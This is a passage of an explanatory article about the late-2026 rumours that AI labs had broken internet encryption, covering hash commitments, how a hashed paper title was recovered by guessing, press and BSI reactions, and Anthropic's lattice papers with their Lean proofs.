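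A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate a text from its hash, or to find two different texts with the same hash.

Someone with a secret can therefore publish its hash today and the secret itself next month. Readers can then hash the secret and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the person who posted the hash either had that exact text at the time or got the hash from someone who did.

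Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose, with less success. In 1610 Galileo circulated a scrambled sentence about Saturn, and Kepler rearranged the letters into a different one about two moons of Mars. An anagram can fit more than one message, so its author could in principle wait to see which message proved true and then claim to have meant it. A hash prevents this because nobody can find a second text that fits.

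The method keeps the text secret only if nobody can guess it. Hash functions are public, so anyone can hash one candidate after another until the result matches. Take an invented title with ten word slots and 20 plausible words for each slot. The number of possible titles is

20^10 ≈ 1.02 × 10^13.

One good graphics card can make a billion guesses a second, so it could try them all in 10,240 seconds, or less than three hours. On average, it would find the right title in half that time.

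Adding a long random string to the title prevents this kind of guessing. The author picks 128 random bits, adds them to the end of the title and hashes the result, then keeps the string secret until it is time to reveal both and prove what was hashed. An attacker who had already guessed the right title would still have to try up to 2^128 endings to confirm it, which at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Hoskinson evidently added no such string, since guessing was enough to find the title behind his hash.

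### How the title came out

Michael DeBono recovered the title using two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own Fable. Aaronson wrote that DeBono had used them to "decrypt" it, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". "Guessing" is the accurate word, because a hash contains no message to decrypt. DeBono did not need to find any weakness in the hash function.

Hoskinson posted at about 01:45 UTC on 30 November, which was still Sunday evening in the United States, and DeBono posted a little over ten hours later. These times come from the posts' ID numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting.

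The real title was harder to guess than the invented one. It has 16 words, counting hyphenated terms as one, and with 20 options for each word, trying every combination at a billion guesses a second would take about 21,000 years. But the words in a mathematics paper's title are not independent. "Cyclotomic", for instance, is nearly always followed by "rings" or "fields". If the title is treated as seven stock phrases with 50 options each (again an invented figure), there are only about 7.8 × 10^11 possibilities, and the search takes 13 minutes. The hard part is drawing up a good list of phrases, and a language model trained on thousands of papers on lattices is well suited to that.

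The match left no real doubt that DeBono had found the text Hoskinson hashed. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 values, so the chance of a wrong title matching by accident is negligible even after many trillions of attempts. But the match could not prove that Anthropic had written a paper with that title, because Hoskinson might have been misinformed or have invented the title as a joke. Aaronson wrote only that "it appears" Anthropic was about to release such a paper. Anthropic published it later that day.

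It is less clear how Hoskinson knew. Aaronson's post at first described him as "one of the many cryptographers briefed on this breakthrough". On 3 December, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quoted a later version, which calls him a cryptocurrency executive and no longer says he was briefed. He is not one of CIRG's 21 members. The hash shows that he had the title, but a title is short enough to pass on in a text message, so having it is poor evidence that he had read the paper. If he got it second-hand, some accurate information was circulating beyond the people Anthropic had told.

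### What a reader could learn from the title

The title is "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank Over ...". Aaronson called it "pretty self-explanatory" for cryptographers.

An attacker needs a quantum computer to run a quantum algorithm, so whatever the paper contained, nobody was about to use it against a bank. "Quasi-polynomial" indicates that the claim is asymptotic. The two new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on module lattices, which are structured. That structure comes from power-of-two cyclotomic rings, whose degree must be a power of two and is 256 in the standards. Together, these terms closely describe the mathematics behind both standards.

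The title could not have belonged to a paper about breaking RSA. It mentions lattices twice but not factoring. More importantly, a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for factoring would be slower than Shor's polynomial-time algorithm for large enough numbers, so nobody would announce it as a breakthrough.

ML-KEM-768 has a rank of only 3, so a reader who had only the title could reasonably have feared that the attack worked on real keys. The effect of the rank became clear only when the paper came out. Aaronson then added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the danger to encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce that growth.

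The phrase "integral lattices" was more worrying because mathematicians ordinarily use it for a very broad class. Readers could not tell from the title alone whether unstructured lattices, the natural fallback if structured ones failed, were safe. Aaronson wrote that problems based on generic lattices were "apparently still standing".

That "apparently" suggests he was not relying on the title alone. He gave three reasons why the result posed no imminent danger: the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and systems built on module lattices are generally not used by themselves. The first is clear from the title, and the third was public knowledge about hybrid key exchange. The title gives no information about the constants, so he had probably learned about them from the people who told him a breakthrough was coming.

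The title also named only a family of problems and did not indicate what would happen to a key of a particular size. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening the assumption that a problem is hard does not necessarily break a standardized system built on it.

By Monday morning in the United States, the public had good evidence that Anthropic's coming paper was about lattices and quantum computers. But evidence about this paper could not rule out that a lab had a separate result about RSA.

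### An account from a reader

On the same Monday, the applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had read the result. None of the five people who had publicly passed on the rumor earlier in November had claimed to have read it. The Information also counts researchers' claims to have seen the findings among the clues that came before the explanation.

Kobeissi's account was much better evidence about the lattice result than anything Musk or Bruckhoff had posted over the weekend. He was a named specialist who claimed to have read the paper, so he risked being proved wrong in a way that someone repeating a rumor does not. Colleagues could ask him about the details and compare his answers with the paper, which appeared the same day. But reading a paper about lattices would have left him no better informed than anyone else about whether RSA-2048 was broken.

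## News reports and the German inquiry

Reporters did not have Anthropic's papers until Monday 30 November. By Friday 27 November, Nature had run the headline "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption?" MIT Technology Review published an explainer on the frenzy, and the New York Post also covered the story, as did Wired and NPR on the Monday. At least six other outlets retold the Guardian's article within two days, in English, Greek and Russian.

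### The Guardian's report

The Guardian published its report on Saturday 28 November. Life.ru's *Банковские счета и государственные секреты под угрозой* (2026), a Russian summary from the same day, links to a page whose address contains the words "global chaos", so some of the alarm in later headlines probably came from the original. The longest paraphrase is Stoxos' *Εταιρείες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης ενδέχεται να έχουν λύσει μαθηματικούς γρίφους* (2026), from a Greek newspaper. In that account, leading scientists believed that AI companies might already have made discoveries that could undermine modern cryptography, and that banks, governments and intelligence services could face the consequences within months.

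The report drew on four named experts. It quoted Aaronson's sentence about "bombshells", and according to Stoxos he also spoke to the newspaper. Steven Murdoch, a professor of computer science at University College London, said that people who had thought AI incapable of interesting mathematics were wrong, "and so it's no longer clear where the limit is". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought it unlikely that any discovery would "undo encryption by the end of the week". The fourth was du Sautoy, who had told BBC Radio 4's *Today* program the day before of his suspicion about the companies' silence.

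The Guardian had done some reporting of its own, but Murdoch was talking about how good AI had become at mathematics, and Woodward about how quickly a discovery could do damage. In the remarks that other outlets reproduced, neither claimed to know of a particular result. Aaronson did have inside information, but he had already published what he was willing to disclose, and he had written on Friday that the breakthrough he knew about posed no imminent danger.

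In *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns*, an article for the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports Murdoch's warning that the move to quantum-resistant encryption, planned for around 2032, would probably miss even that date. The likely delay was a reason to worry about a practical break whether or not anyone had found one. Institutions had timed their replacement of RSA and elliptic curves to the expected arrival of quantum computers, but an attack that ran on ordinary computers could come much sooner.

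The retellings disagree about who used the phrase "well-attested rumours". The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) mentions several unnamed researchers who had heard "well-attested rumours" that the labs had algorithms for breaking public-key cryptography in polynomial time. Uniting Now's newsletter *AI Labs Reportedly Sitting on “Bombshell” Revelations That Could Cause Global Chaos* (2026) attributes the phrase to Aaronson, and Stoxos attributes a similar expression to him. If the phrase was his, The Guardian may have had no source for the rumor beyond Aaronson, whom everybody was already quoting. If it came from other researchers, the newspaper had found more people who had heard the rumor, though none of the retellings mentions anyone who had seen such an algorithm.

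The claim about polynomial time was also broader than the one about factoring, since public-key cryptography includes elliptic curves and lattices as well as RSA. The title of Anthropic's main paper begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms". Somebody who heard that title described and forgot "quasi" and "quantum" would think the paper presented polynomial algorithms for breaking a kind of public-key cryptography, which would be an emergency rather than a theoretical advance. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the factoring rumor had mentioned polynomial time since mid-November.

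### How other outlets retold it

The News International published its version at 07:01 GMT on Saturday. It used the remarks by Murdoch and Woodward, which Faisal credits to The Guardian, without mentioning that newspaper. A reader of both articles could easily have concluded that two newspapers had investigated the rumor and reached the same result, when both articles relied on the same interviews.

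Four of the retellings differed in what they kept:

| Retelling | Date | Credits The Guardian | Aaronson's reservations | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The News International | 28 November | No | Quotes his doubts about what the bombshells were | Disruption in "as soon as a few months" |
| Life.ru | 28 November | Yes | Reports that he did not know the details | None |
| Uniting Now | 28 November | Yes | Leaves them out | Months to rebuild defenses, if the fears proved right |
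| Faisal | 29 November | Yes | Reports his post of 27 November | A result could surface "in as soon as a few months" |

The body of Faisal's article gives Aaronson's view that a result affecting the security of banks and governments could surface within a few months. The headline ends "Banks May Have Months, Not Years", which turns a guess about when a discovery might become public into a deadline for banks. Banks could have much longer after a discovery becomes public, as they have had with RSA since Shor's discovery.

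Faisal's article is much more careful than its headline. It calls the claim "a rumour, not a confirmed discovery", and explains that none of the published AI results breaks modern encryption. Like Life.ru, it adds that mathematical research could strengthen confidence in encryption if it showed that no fast attack exists. Uniting Now, by contrast, warns that AI could "hand hackers a master key" to current secrets and to those eavesdroppers have already recorded.

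Not every headline that Saturday was alarming. At about midday in Germany, the trade site Dr. Web published Seyfferth's *Dass KI die Internetverschlüsselung geknackt hat, ist bisher unbelegt* (2026; "There is so far no evidence that AI has cracked internet encryption"). The article advised companies to check which encryption methods they used.

By Monday, other publications were criticizing the coverage. *Tech Security* (2026), in the small culture magazine Stanisland Magazine, complained that the press had sensationalized Aaronson's comments, which people had misinterpreted over the weekend. This criticism is fair for the headlines but less fair for The News International's article, which opened luridly with human extinction but quoted Aaronson's doubts further down.

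### The governor of the Bank of England

Several of these articles also cited Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported on 26 November that Bailey had warned that AI-driven mathematical research threatened the financial system's encryption. He said the companies developing the newest models were themselves worried that those models "have become much stronger". The Bank had also, for the first time, told financial institutions to prioritize updating their encryption.

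This was better evidence than another post on X, because Bailey was describing concerns that AI companies had expressed. The Bank was also unlikely to have issued an instruction that would cost money to follow without a serious reason. But a company can worry about how powerful its models are without having broken a cryptosystem. Faisal describes the instruction as a precaution in case advances in AI or quantum computing break today's codes, and nothing in Bailey's reported remarks suggests that a company had told him of a specific discovery.

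The retellings made the warning sound more like inside knowledge. Uniting Now opened by saying that "financial officials" were among those warning that the labs might be hiding breakthroughs. Bailey's reported remarks contain no such accusation. Life.ru reported more modestly that he had urged developers to be careful about releasing new models.

### What the German agency was examining

On Monday 30 November, Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), announced that it was reviewing the claim that someone had broken RSA-2048. The BSI advises the government and companies on which cryptographic methods to use. EconoTimes' *Germany’s BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026) reported that the agency had opened the review after Musk's reply to Bruckhoff. The agency's cryptographers were assessing the claim and following developments,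 but they did not confirm that RSA-2048 was compromised.

The review was therefore a consequence of the rumor and not evidence for it. A national computer security agency would have had good reason to examine such a claim from someone as prominent as Musk even if it thought the claim very probably false, because the damage would be enormous if it were true. Since the BSI would probably have opened the same review either way, news of it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether RSA was broken. The review would have counted as evidence if the agency had begun it before Musk's reply or had cited a source of its own.

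The cryptographers probably had little to examine, since they had no method to test and no named laboratory to ask for a demonstration. They could search the public literature and ask companies and friendly governments what they knew, but finding nothing would not have shown that nobody had a secret method.

Breaking 2,048-bit keys would also have affected the BSI less than the headlines implied, because its technical guidelines had for several years recommended RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits. The BSI had chosen that length to leave a margin for ordinary progress in factoring. An organization that followed the guidelines would already have stopped relying on 2,048-bit keys, but a polynomial-time method might have made the longer keys unsafe too.

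The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported the news fairly. The AI-generated summary above the article notes that no AI lab had confirmed the claim, that experts remained skeptical, and that the BSI would give no further assessment until the review was complete. The inquiry had only just become public, and the day's reports contained no finding.

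Small changes of wording made the inquiry sound more serious. EconoTimes described Musk's reply as a "Musk claim" that RSA-2048 might be breakable, although he had said only that he had heard it. *Nemecko preveruje tvrdenia o prelomení šifrovacieho algoritmu RSA-2048* (2026), a report by the Slovak news agency TASR on Teraz.sk, presented the whole country as the investigator. Its title means "Germany is checking claims that the RSA-2048 encryption algorithm was broken", but the summary beneath it noted that experts generally consider RSA-2048 secure.

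Dr. Web's coverage shows the effect most clearly. Seyfferth had reported on Saturday that there was no evidence, but on Monday afternoon the site published Seyfferth's article *Das BSI prüft, ob die Verschlüsselung RSA-2048 geknackt ist* ("The BSI is checking whether RSA-2048 encryption is cracked") (2026). The word "claim" appeared in the summary but not in the headline, and the summary also included advice that companies should now list their keys. Nobody had produced new evidence about RSA over the weekend. Musk had posted a reply, and an agency had reacted to it, which put the rumor in an official context.

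The advice to list keys was useful, but on a page about an official inquiry it could easily look like a response to a confirmed danger. Similarly, *Wettlauf gegen die KI* (2026), from the regional German newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung, asks in its summary whether an AI has cracked one of the world's most important encryption methods, and describes what such a breakthrough "could" mean for banks. But in its full headline it promises to explain why banks "must" rebuild their security systems. Banks had already needed to do so for years because of quantum computers.

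### Reports about the coming announcement

Reuters reported, citing its sources, that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. Most of the other coverage lacked such a specific prediction about a named company, and the lattice papers soon confirmed this one. The report gave readers who trusted it good reason to think that at least one of the "bombshells" was about the new standards rather than RSA.

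Several news outlets went further, with headlines saying that Anthropic "reportedly breaks" ML-KEM. These were closer to the truth than the posts about RSA, because the title that DeBono recovered referred to the mathematics behind ML-KEM. But the title did not state how much computation an attack on a real key would take, so it could not justify the word "breaks".

"Reportedly" did not solve this problem. Writers use the word when they have not confirmed a story, so readers may wonder whether Anthropic has done what the headline describes. Anthropic did have a result, but the headline was wrong about what that result could do. Somebody who saw "reportedly breaks ML-KEM" on Sunday and Anthropic's papers on Monday could have concluded that the company had confirmed the break. "Reportedly finds a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM" would have been accurate.

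To do better, a reporter needed to reach someone who had read the results, such as Kobeissi or a member of the review group who had received them early. Those members may have felt bound to keep the results private until publication. Even a cryptographer who was free to talk could have vouched only for the lattice papers, not for other work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### "Cracked", "theoretical" and "refuted"

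Once the papers were public, reporters could read Anthropic's own description of the results and ask any cryptographer to comment, so they no longer needed a private source. Headlines still differed. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC both used "crack", the same verb used in the RSA rumor all week, although the papers did not let anyone read protected messages.

In Germany, by contrast, many journalists could draw on the Science Media Center, which collects comments from researchers for the press. On Tuesday 1 December it published *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung* (Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues, 2026), in which four professors confirmed that there was no immediate danger and that existing recommendations remained valid for the time being. The center's introduction described the days of speculation as "probably" exaggerated. It also presented Anthropic's assurance that the methods posed no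 acute danger separately from the researchers' confirmation, so readers could see that they did not have to rely on the company's word.

Two regional newspapers were less cautious. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Galaktischer Aufwand* (2026) said in its headline that AI had not cracked "the encryption", while its summary called Anthropic's attacks theoretical. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* (2026) said the rumors of cracked encryption had been refuted. Both articles based their reassurance on an expert judgment that the attacks would need a "galactic" amount of computation.

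The word "galactic" may have been meant in a technical sense. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it beats its rivals only on inputs larger than anyone will ever need to process. A newspaper reader would more naturally take "galactic effort" to mean "a great deal of effort". Either meaning supports the conclusion that the published attack could not threaten keys in use. The technical meaning also explains how the same algorithm can be a major advance for theorists.

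But the judgment was about an attack on lattices, while the rumor that Musk had repeated, and that the BSI had started to examine the day before, was about RSA. Rhein-Zeitung's headline was justified only if the lattice papers were the rumor's sole basis, and nobody outside the labs could have known that on 1 December. A lab that had published one harmless result might still have a dangerous one it had not published. The Science Media Center allowed for this by writing "probably" in its introduction, whereas the newspaper wrote "refuted".

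Both the alarming and the reassuring headlines wrongly treated a result about lattices as evidence about the rumor. Some writers took the result as confirmation, while others took its weakness as disproof. The attack that Anthropic had published was theoretical, but that gave no indication of the strength of anything the labs had withheld.

Two days after this reassurance, following a warning from the US National Security Agency, the technology site Android Authority published *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026). The site asked in a subheading whether AI had cracked the encryption used by banks and infrastructure. Nature had asked almost the same question six days earlier.

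## The four papers of 30 November

The journalists who wrote "crack" and those who wrote "refuted" were reacting to the same four papers. Anthropic posted them, along with proofs in Lean, on Monday 30 November on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reported that the company had used unreleased Claude models for the research. Naru News' explainer *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) says Anthropic credited an internal research model with finding the main method. Outsiders could not rerun that model on the same problem, but they didn't need to, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

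The main paper counts against structured lattices, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured ones. Anthropic also reported which kinds of attack it had failed to find. Outsiders can check the theorems, but they have to rely on the company's account of what it failed to find.

### The main result

The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) gives its running time as

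n^(poly(k) · log n)

As before, n is the degree, the side length of each structured block, and k is the rank, the number of blocks along each side of the public table. Poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in k, such as k² or 5k³ + k, that CIRG does not specify. In base 2, log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1, so log 256 is 8. The formula omits other factors that grow only polynomially with the length of the input, because they make little difference when n is very large.

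If k is fixed, poly(k) is a constant, c, and the running time becomes n^(c log₂ n). The algorithm is quasi-polynomial because the exponent increases by c every time n doubles, whereas the exponent in a polynomial such as n³ never changes. The running time still grows much more slowly than cryptographers had counted on. Written as a power of 2, it is 2^(c(log₂ n)²). When n goes from 256 to 65,536, the exponent of 2 becomes four times as large, compared with 256 times as large for an attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps.

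The speed-up depends on k staying small. If a lattice is built from a great many tiny blocks, with n = 2, then log n is 1 and the formula reduces to 2^poly(k), which is no longer quasi-polynomial. Such a lattice has almost no structure left, so it makes sense that an algorithm that exploits structure would lose its advantage.

The algorithm also doesn't apply to every problem on these lattices. CIRG says that it covers "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, forms of the learning-with-errors problem that have one structured block and several, respectively. The formula contains only n and k, but a real cryptosystem has other settings. In ML-KEM, for example, arithmetic wraps around at 3,329, and the secret errors are never larger than 3. Ryan notes that these two settings have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds.

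Theorists cared about the result because the algorithm gets its speed from structure that the best practical attacks ignore. The main paper proves that for very large n this structure weakens security, at least against an attacker with a quantum computer.

### Why a faster algorithm can be slower in use

The formula doesn't give a running time for any particular key, and inferring one from it can be misleading. For example, suppose method A takes 2^(n/2) steps and method B takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²). Method A is exponential and method B is quasi-polynomial, so B takes fewer steps once n is large enough.

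| Degree n | Method A | Method B | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 | A |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 | A |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 | A |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 | B |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 | B |

At n = 256, B takes 2^1152 times as many steps as A. It first takes fewer steps than A at n = 8,192, but even there nobody could run it, because it would need 2^3380 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). A theorist can correctly call B a huge improvement on A, although neither will ever recover a key of that size.

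The comparison depends heavily on the number 20, which the quasi-polynomial label hides. If it were 2, both methods would take 2^128 steps at n = 256. If it were 1, method B would take only 2^64 steps, which a well-funded attacker could carry out if they were steps on an ordinary computer. All three versions of B have a running time of n^(O(log n)), the form that CIRG gives for fixed rank, where O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether an attack is practical, and the hidden constants had to be worked out. By CIRG's estimate, attacking even the smallest real keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

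The next theoretical advance might therefore not be the one to worry about. A polynomial method that takes n^200 steps would be a more impressive theoretical result than method B, but at n = 256 it would take 2^1600 steps, which is more than B takes. Cutting the 20 in B's step count to 1 would break every key with n = 256, even though it would not change the theory.

Choosing a stronger ML-KEM or ML-DSA key does not move a user down the table above, because n stays at 256 and only k rises. ML-KEM's three sizes have k values of 2, 3 and 4.

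The effect of raising k depends on the polynomial. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old attack takes 2^(nk/2) operations and the new one takes 2^(20k³(log₂ n)²). At n = 256, going from k = 2 to k = 4 raises the old attack from 2^256 to 2^512 operations and the new one from 2^10240 to 2^81920, so the new attack is even slower relative to the old one against the stronger key. If poly(k) grew only in proportion to k, both exponents would double, and the new attack would still be slower.

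The theorem fits a third scheme, FN-DSA, more closely. Ryan includes it among the standards whose security analysis the result could affect, while CIRG names only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as current standards. FN-DSA is a signature scheme with a degree n of 512 or 1,024, and its stronger version uses the larger n. Both degrees are tiny compared with the "extremely large" ones for which Ryan says the attack works. But a designer who increased n to make a much stronger FN-DSA key would get less protection from each doubling than before. In the invented table, doubling n from 8,192 to 16,384 would add 4,096 to method A's exponent and only 540 to method B's.

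### The case for unstructured lattices

CIRG says other findings in Anthropic's report strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography built on unstructured lattices. That foundation consists largely of theorems called reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another, so the first is at least as hard as the second.

Cryptographers need reductions because a key is a random instance of a problem, and a problem can be very hard in the worst case but easy for most random instances. In 2005 the computer scientist Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum method for approximately solving two older problems on every lattice of a given dimension, including the hardest ones. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the lattice, and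 the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. People had failed for decades to solve these problems efficiently, so Regev's theorem was a good reason to trust learning with errors.

Most reductions of this kind are too loose to guarantee anything about keys of practical size. A better reduction mainly increases confidence that the design has no hidden flaw, and rarely allows shorter keys.

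Structured lattices have reductions too, but only from problems on structured lattices. A proof that Module-LWE is at least as hard as some problem on module lattices remains correct, but guarantees less once that problem has a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. On its own, Anthropic's main result therefore weakens part of the theoretical support for structured lattices but does not affect the support for unstructured ones.

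The phrase "integral lattices" in the main paper's title had also raised a worry about cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, but Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on any mainstream cryptosystem of that kind. A theorem about one problem on a broad class of lattices may not help anyone solve the particular problem that a cryptosystem uses.

According to Anthropic, it also had not found a better way to attack mainstream lattice systems of either sort with ordinary computers. This mattered more to the public than any of the theorems, because such an attack could begin the same day.

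A failed search is stronger evidence if the searcher looked hard. The model that found nothing against unstructured lattices belonged to a company whose models had just found something important against structured ones, so it was plainly able to do original work in the field. But outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether it had spent an hour or a month on unstructured lattices. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each.

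Anthropic's assurance also covered only its own work. CIRG mentions in a footnote recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and are separate from Anthropic's work. "Slightly" suggests that these results are also asymptotic, but they mean that by the end of November two separate lines of work had somewhat weakened the theoretical security of structured lattices. Anthropic's assurance was also limited to lattices. It did not cover RSA, elliptic curves or anything else, so it did not rule out the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced five days later.

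People who want to avoid structured lattices can already use FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method built on unstructured ones. The public key in its middle size is 15,632 bytes, compared with 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM-768, which aims at the same level of security. A home broadband user would hardly notice the difference on one connection, but a company that handles billions of connections a day would, and so would the maker of a small device with little memory.

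### What the computer checked

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author defines the objects involved, states the theorem and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from the definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, the proof does not compile. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the definitions and the statement.

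In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, the mathematicians Lukas Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn colleagues who want to use AI for such work that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means. The reader still has to read the statement itself.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, and the author would soon notice the mistake.

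A mistake in the other direction is harder to catch. For example, a theorem that an algorithm is fast could rely on a definition of "running time" that counts the slowest operation as taking no time. The formal statement would then be true and perhaps easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof, but the result would have no bearing on real computers.

Buzzard was writing on 12 November, before the lattice papers came out, and was mainly concerned with the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. Of these, 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with a Lean proof"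 could easily have assumed that the computer had checked a proof of the conjecture.

Anthropic took some care to prevent this sort of confusion by including a file about "departures" in its lattice code. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo links to the file in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to support his point that formal correctness does not establish equivalence to every published claim. DeMillo has been skeptical of machine-checked proof since the 1970s and keeps a record of what he considers hype about it, so he was likely to stress the gaps. But he is right on this point, and Anthropic's own file supports it.

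A formal proof can differ from its source papers without containing an error. In September, Justin Asher used AI agents to compare Anthropic's earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the papers it drew on. He found that some intermediate results covered only the special curves the proof needed, and that others used different definitions from the originals (Asher 2026, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*). None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical mistake in the code or the papers. The final theorem was also stated correctly. It requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, which avoids the problem in Buzzard's example.

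Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case, though, because its final statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers. If that line is right, departures elsewhere in the proof do not matter. A theorem about the running time of a quantum algorithm needs formal definitions of a quantum computation, its cost and the lattice problem it solves, and a departure in any of these could change what the theorem means. The lattice proofs therefore need a closer human reading than the Fermat proof did, even if they are much shorter.

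Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The kernel can also have faults. In August 2026, one of Lean's developers described a "soundness bug" in it, a flaw that can let a false proof through. Buzzard says some people cite the bug as a reason to distrust Lean altogether, a view he considers too strong.

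The Lean proofs make errors in the lattice papers' reasoning very unlikely. Human readers had to judge whether the formal theorems matched the papers, and several cryptographers had had the results for two weeks when CIRG published its assessment, which reports no error. But two of the statements that mattered most to the public were not theorems with proofs, so Lean had no part in them. "Not practical against today's keys" depends on an estimate of the resources an attack would need, and "we found no better attack on ordinary computers" reports the result of a search.

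### Yilei Chen's claim of 2024

Cryptographers had a similar scare two and a half years earlier, though it did not involve Lean. On 10 April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper with an even more alarming result. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, provided the errors were small enough compared with the number at which the arithmetic wraps around.

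The claim was about unstructured lattices. Chen combined the algorithm with Regev's reduction, which cryptographers had used as an argument for security. Under that reduction, solving learning with errors also means solving the older problems on every lattice. Chen concluded that a quantum computer could solve them in polynomial time to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. This is a loose approximation: at n = 256, it would mean distinguishing a lattice whose shortest step has length 1 from one whose shortest step is longer than about 69 billion. Even so, according to the abstract, no previously known quantum method could do this for all lattices in polynomial or even subexponential time.

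Like Anthropic's algorithm, Chen's would not have broken the systems that NIST was standardizing, because the errors in those systems were too large for it. But it would have damaged the theory more, because no kind of lattice would have been clearly safe to switch to.

The claim lasted eight days. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen acknowledged it the same day, wrote that there was no known way to fix it, and withdrew the main claim.

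Lean would have caught this error. A formal proof of Chen's theorem would have failed to compile at the faulty step, and Chen would have known before anyone else. In 2024 this was not realistic, since translating a long and original paper into Lean could take a team of specialists months or years. By November 2026, Liehr and colleagues were offering mathematicians a basic set of prompts that an AI could use to formalize any paper under 150 pages, provided it was self-contained apart from results already in Lean's standard library.

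After Chen's claim failed in 2024, people had a sensible reason to wait before believing another quantum attack on lattices, but it was a weaker reason than it looked. Outside specialists had already had Anthropic's results for 14 days when they became public, nearly twice as long as Chen's claim lasted, and the formal proofs had passed a test that Chen's argument would have failed. The new theorem probably wasn't going to be refuted within a week.

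### Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic concluded that its results had no practical consequences for now but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The main paper calls the method "galactic", as Naru News reports, and describes it as impractical for the key sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic sells AI models and could gain from making a discovery sound important, so it deserves credit for including this limit in the paper itself.

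The two halves of the conclusion are compatible because a secret may need protection long after its key was used. A browser discards each connection's key soon after using it, but an eavesdropper can record the encrypted traffic and keep it until better attacks exist. A person who sends a medical file today needs ML-KEM to withstand the attacks of 2050, which is now slightly less certain.

The elliptic-curve part of a hybrid key exchange is a good defense if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. It would add effectively no protection against a future version of this attack, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run Anthropic's algorithm could use Shor's algorithm to break the elliptic curve with a tiny fraction of the effort. Engineers could add protection by pairing ML-KEM with a second post-quantum method that does not use structured lattices.

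## What outside cryptographers concluded

Lean could not check Anthropic's claim that the attack was useless against keys in use, so outsiders had good reason to want a second opinion. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published the first outside assessment on 30 November, the same day as the papers.

### The cost of the attack

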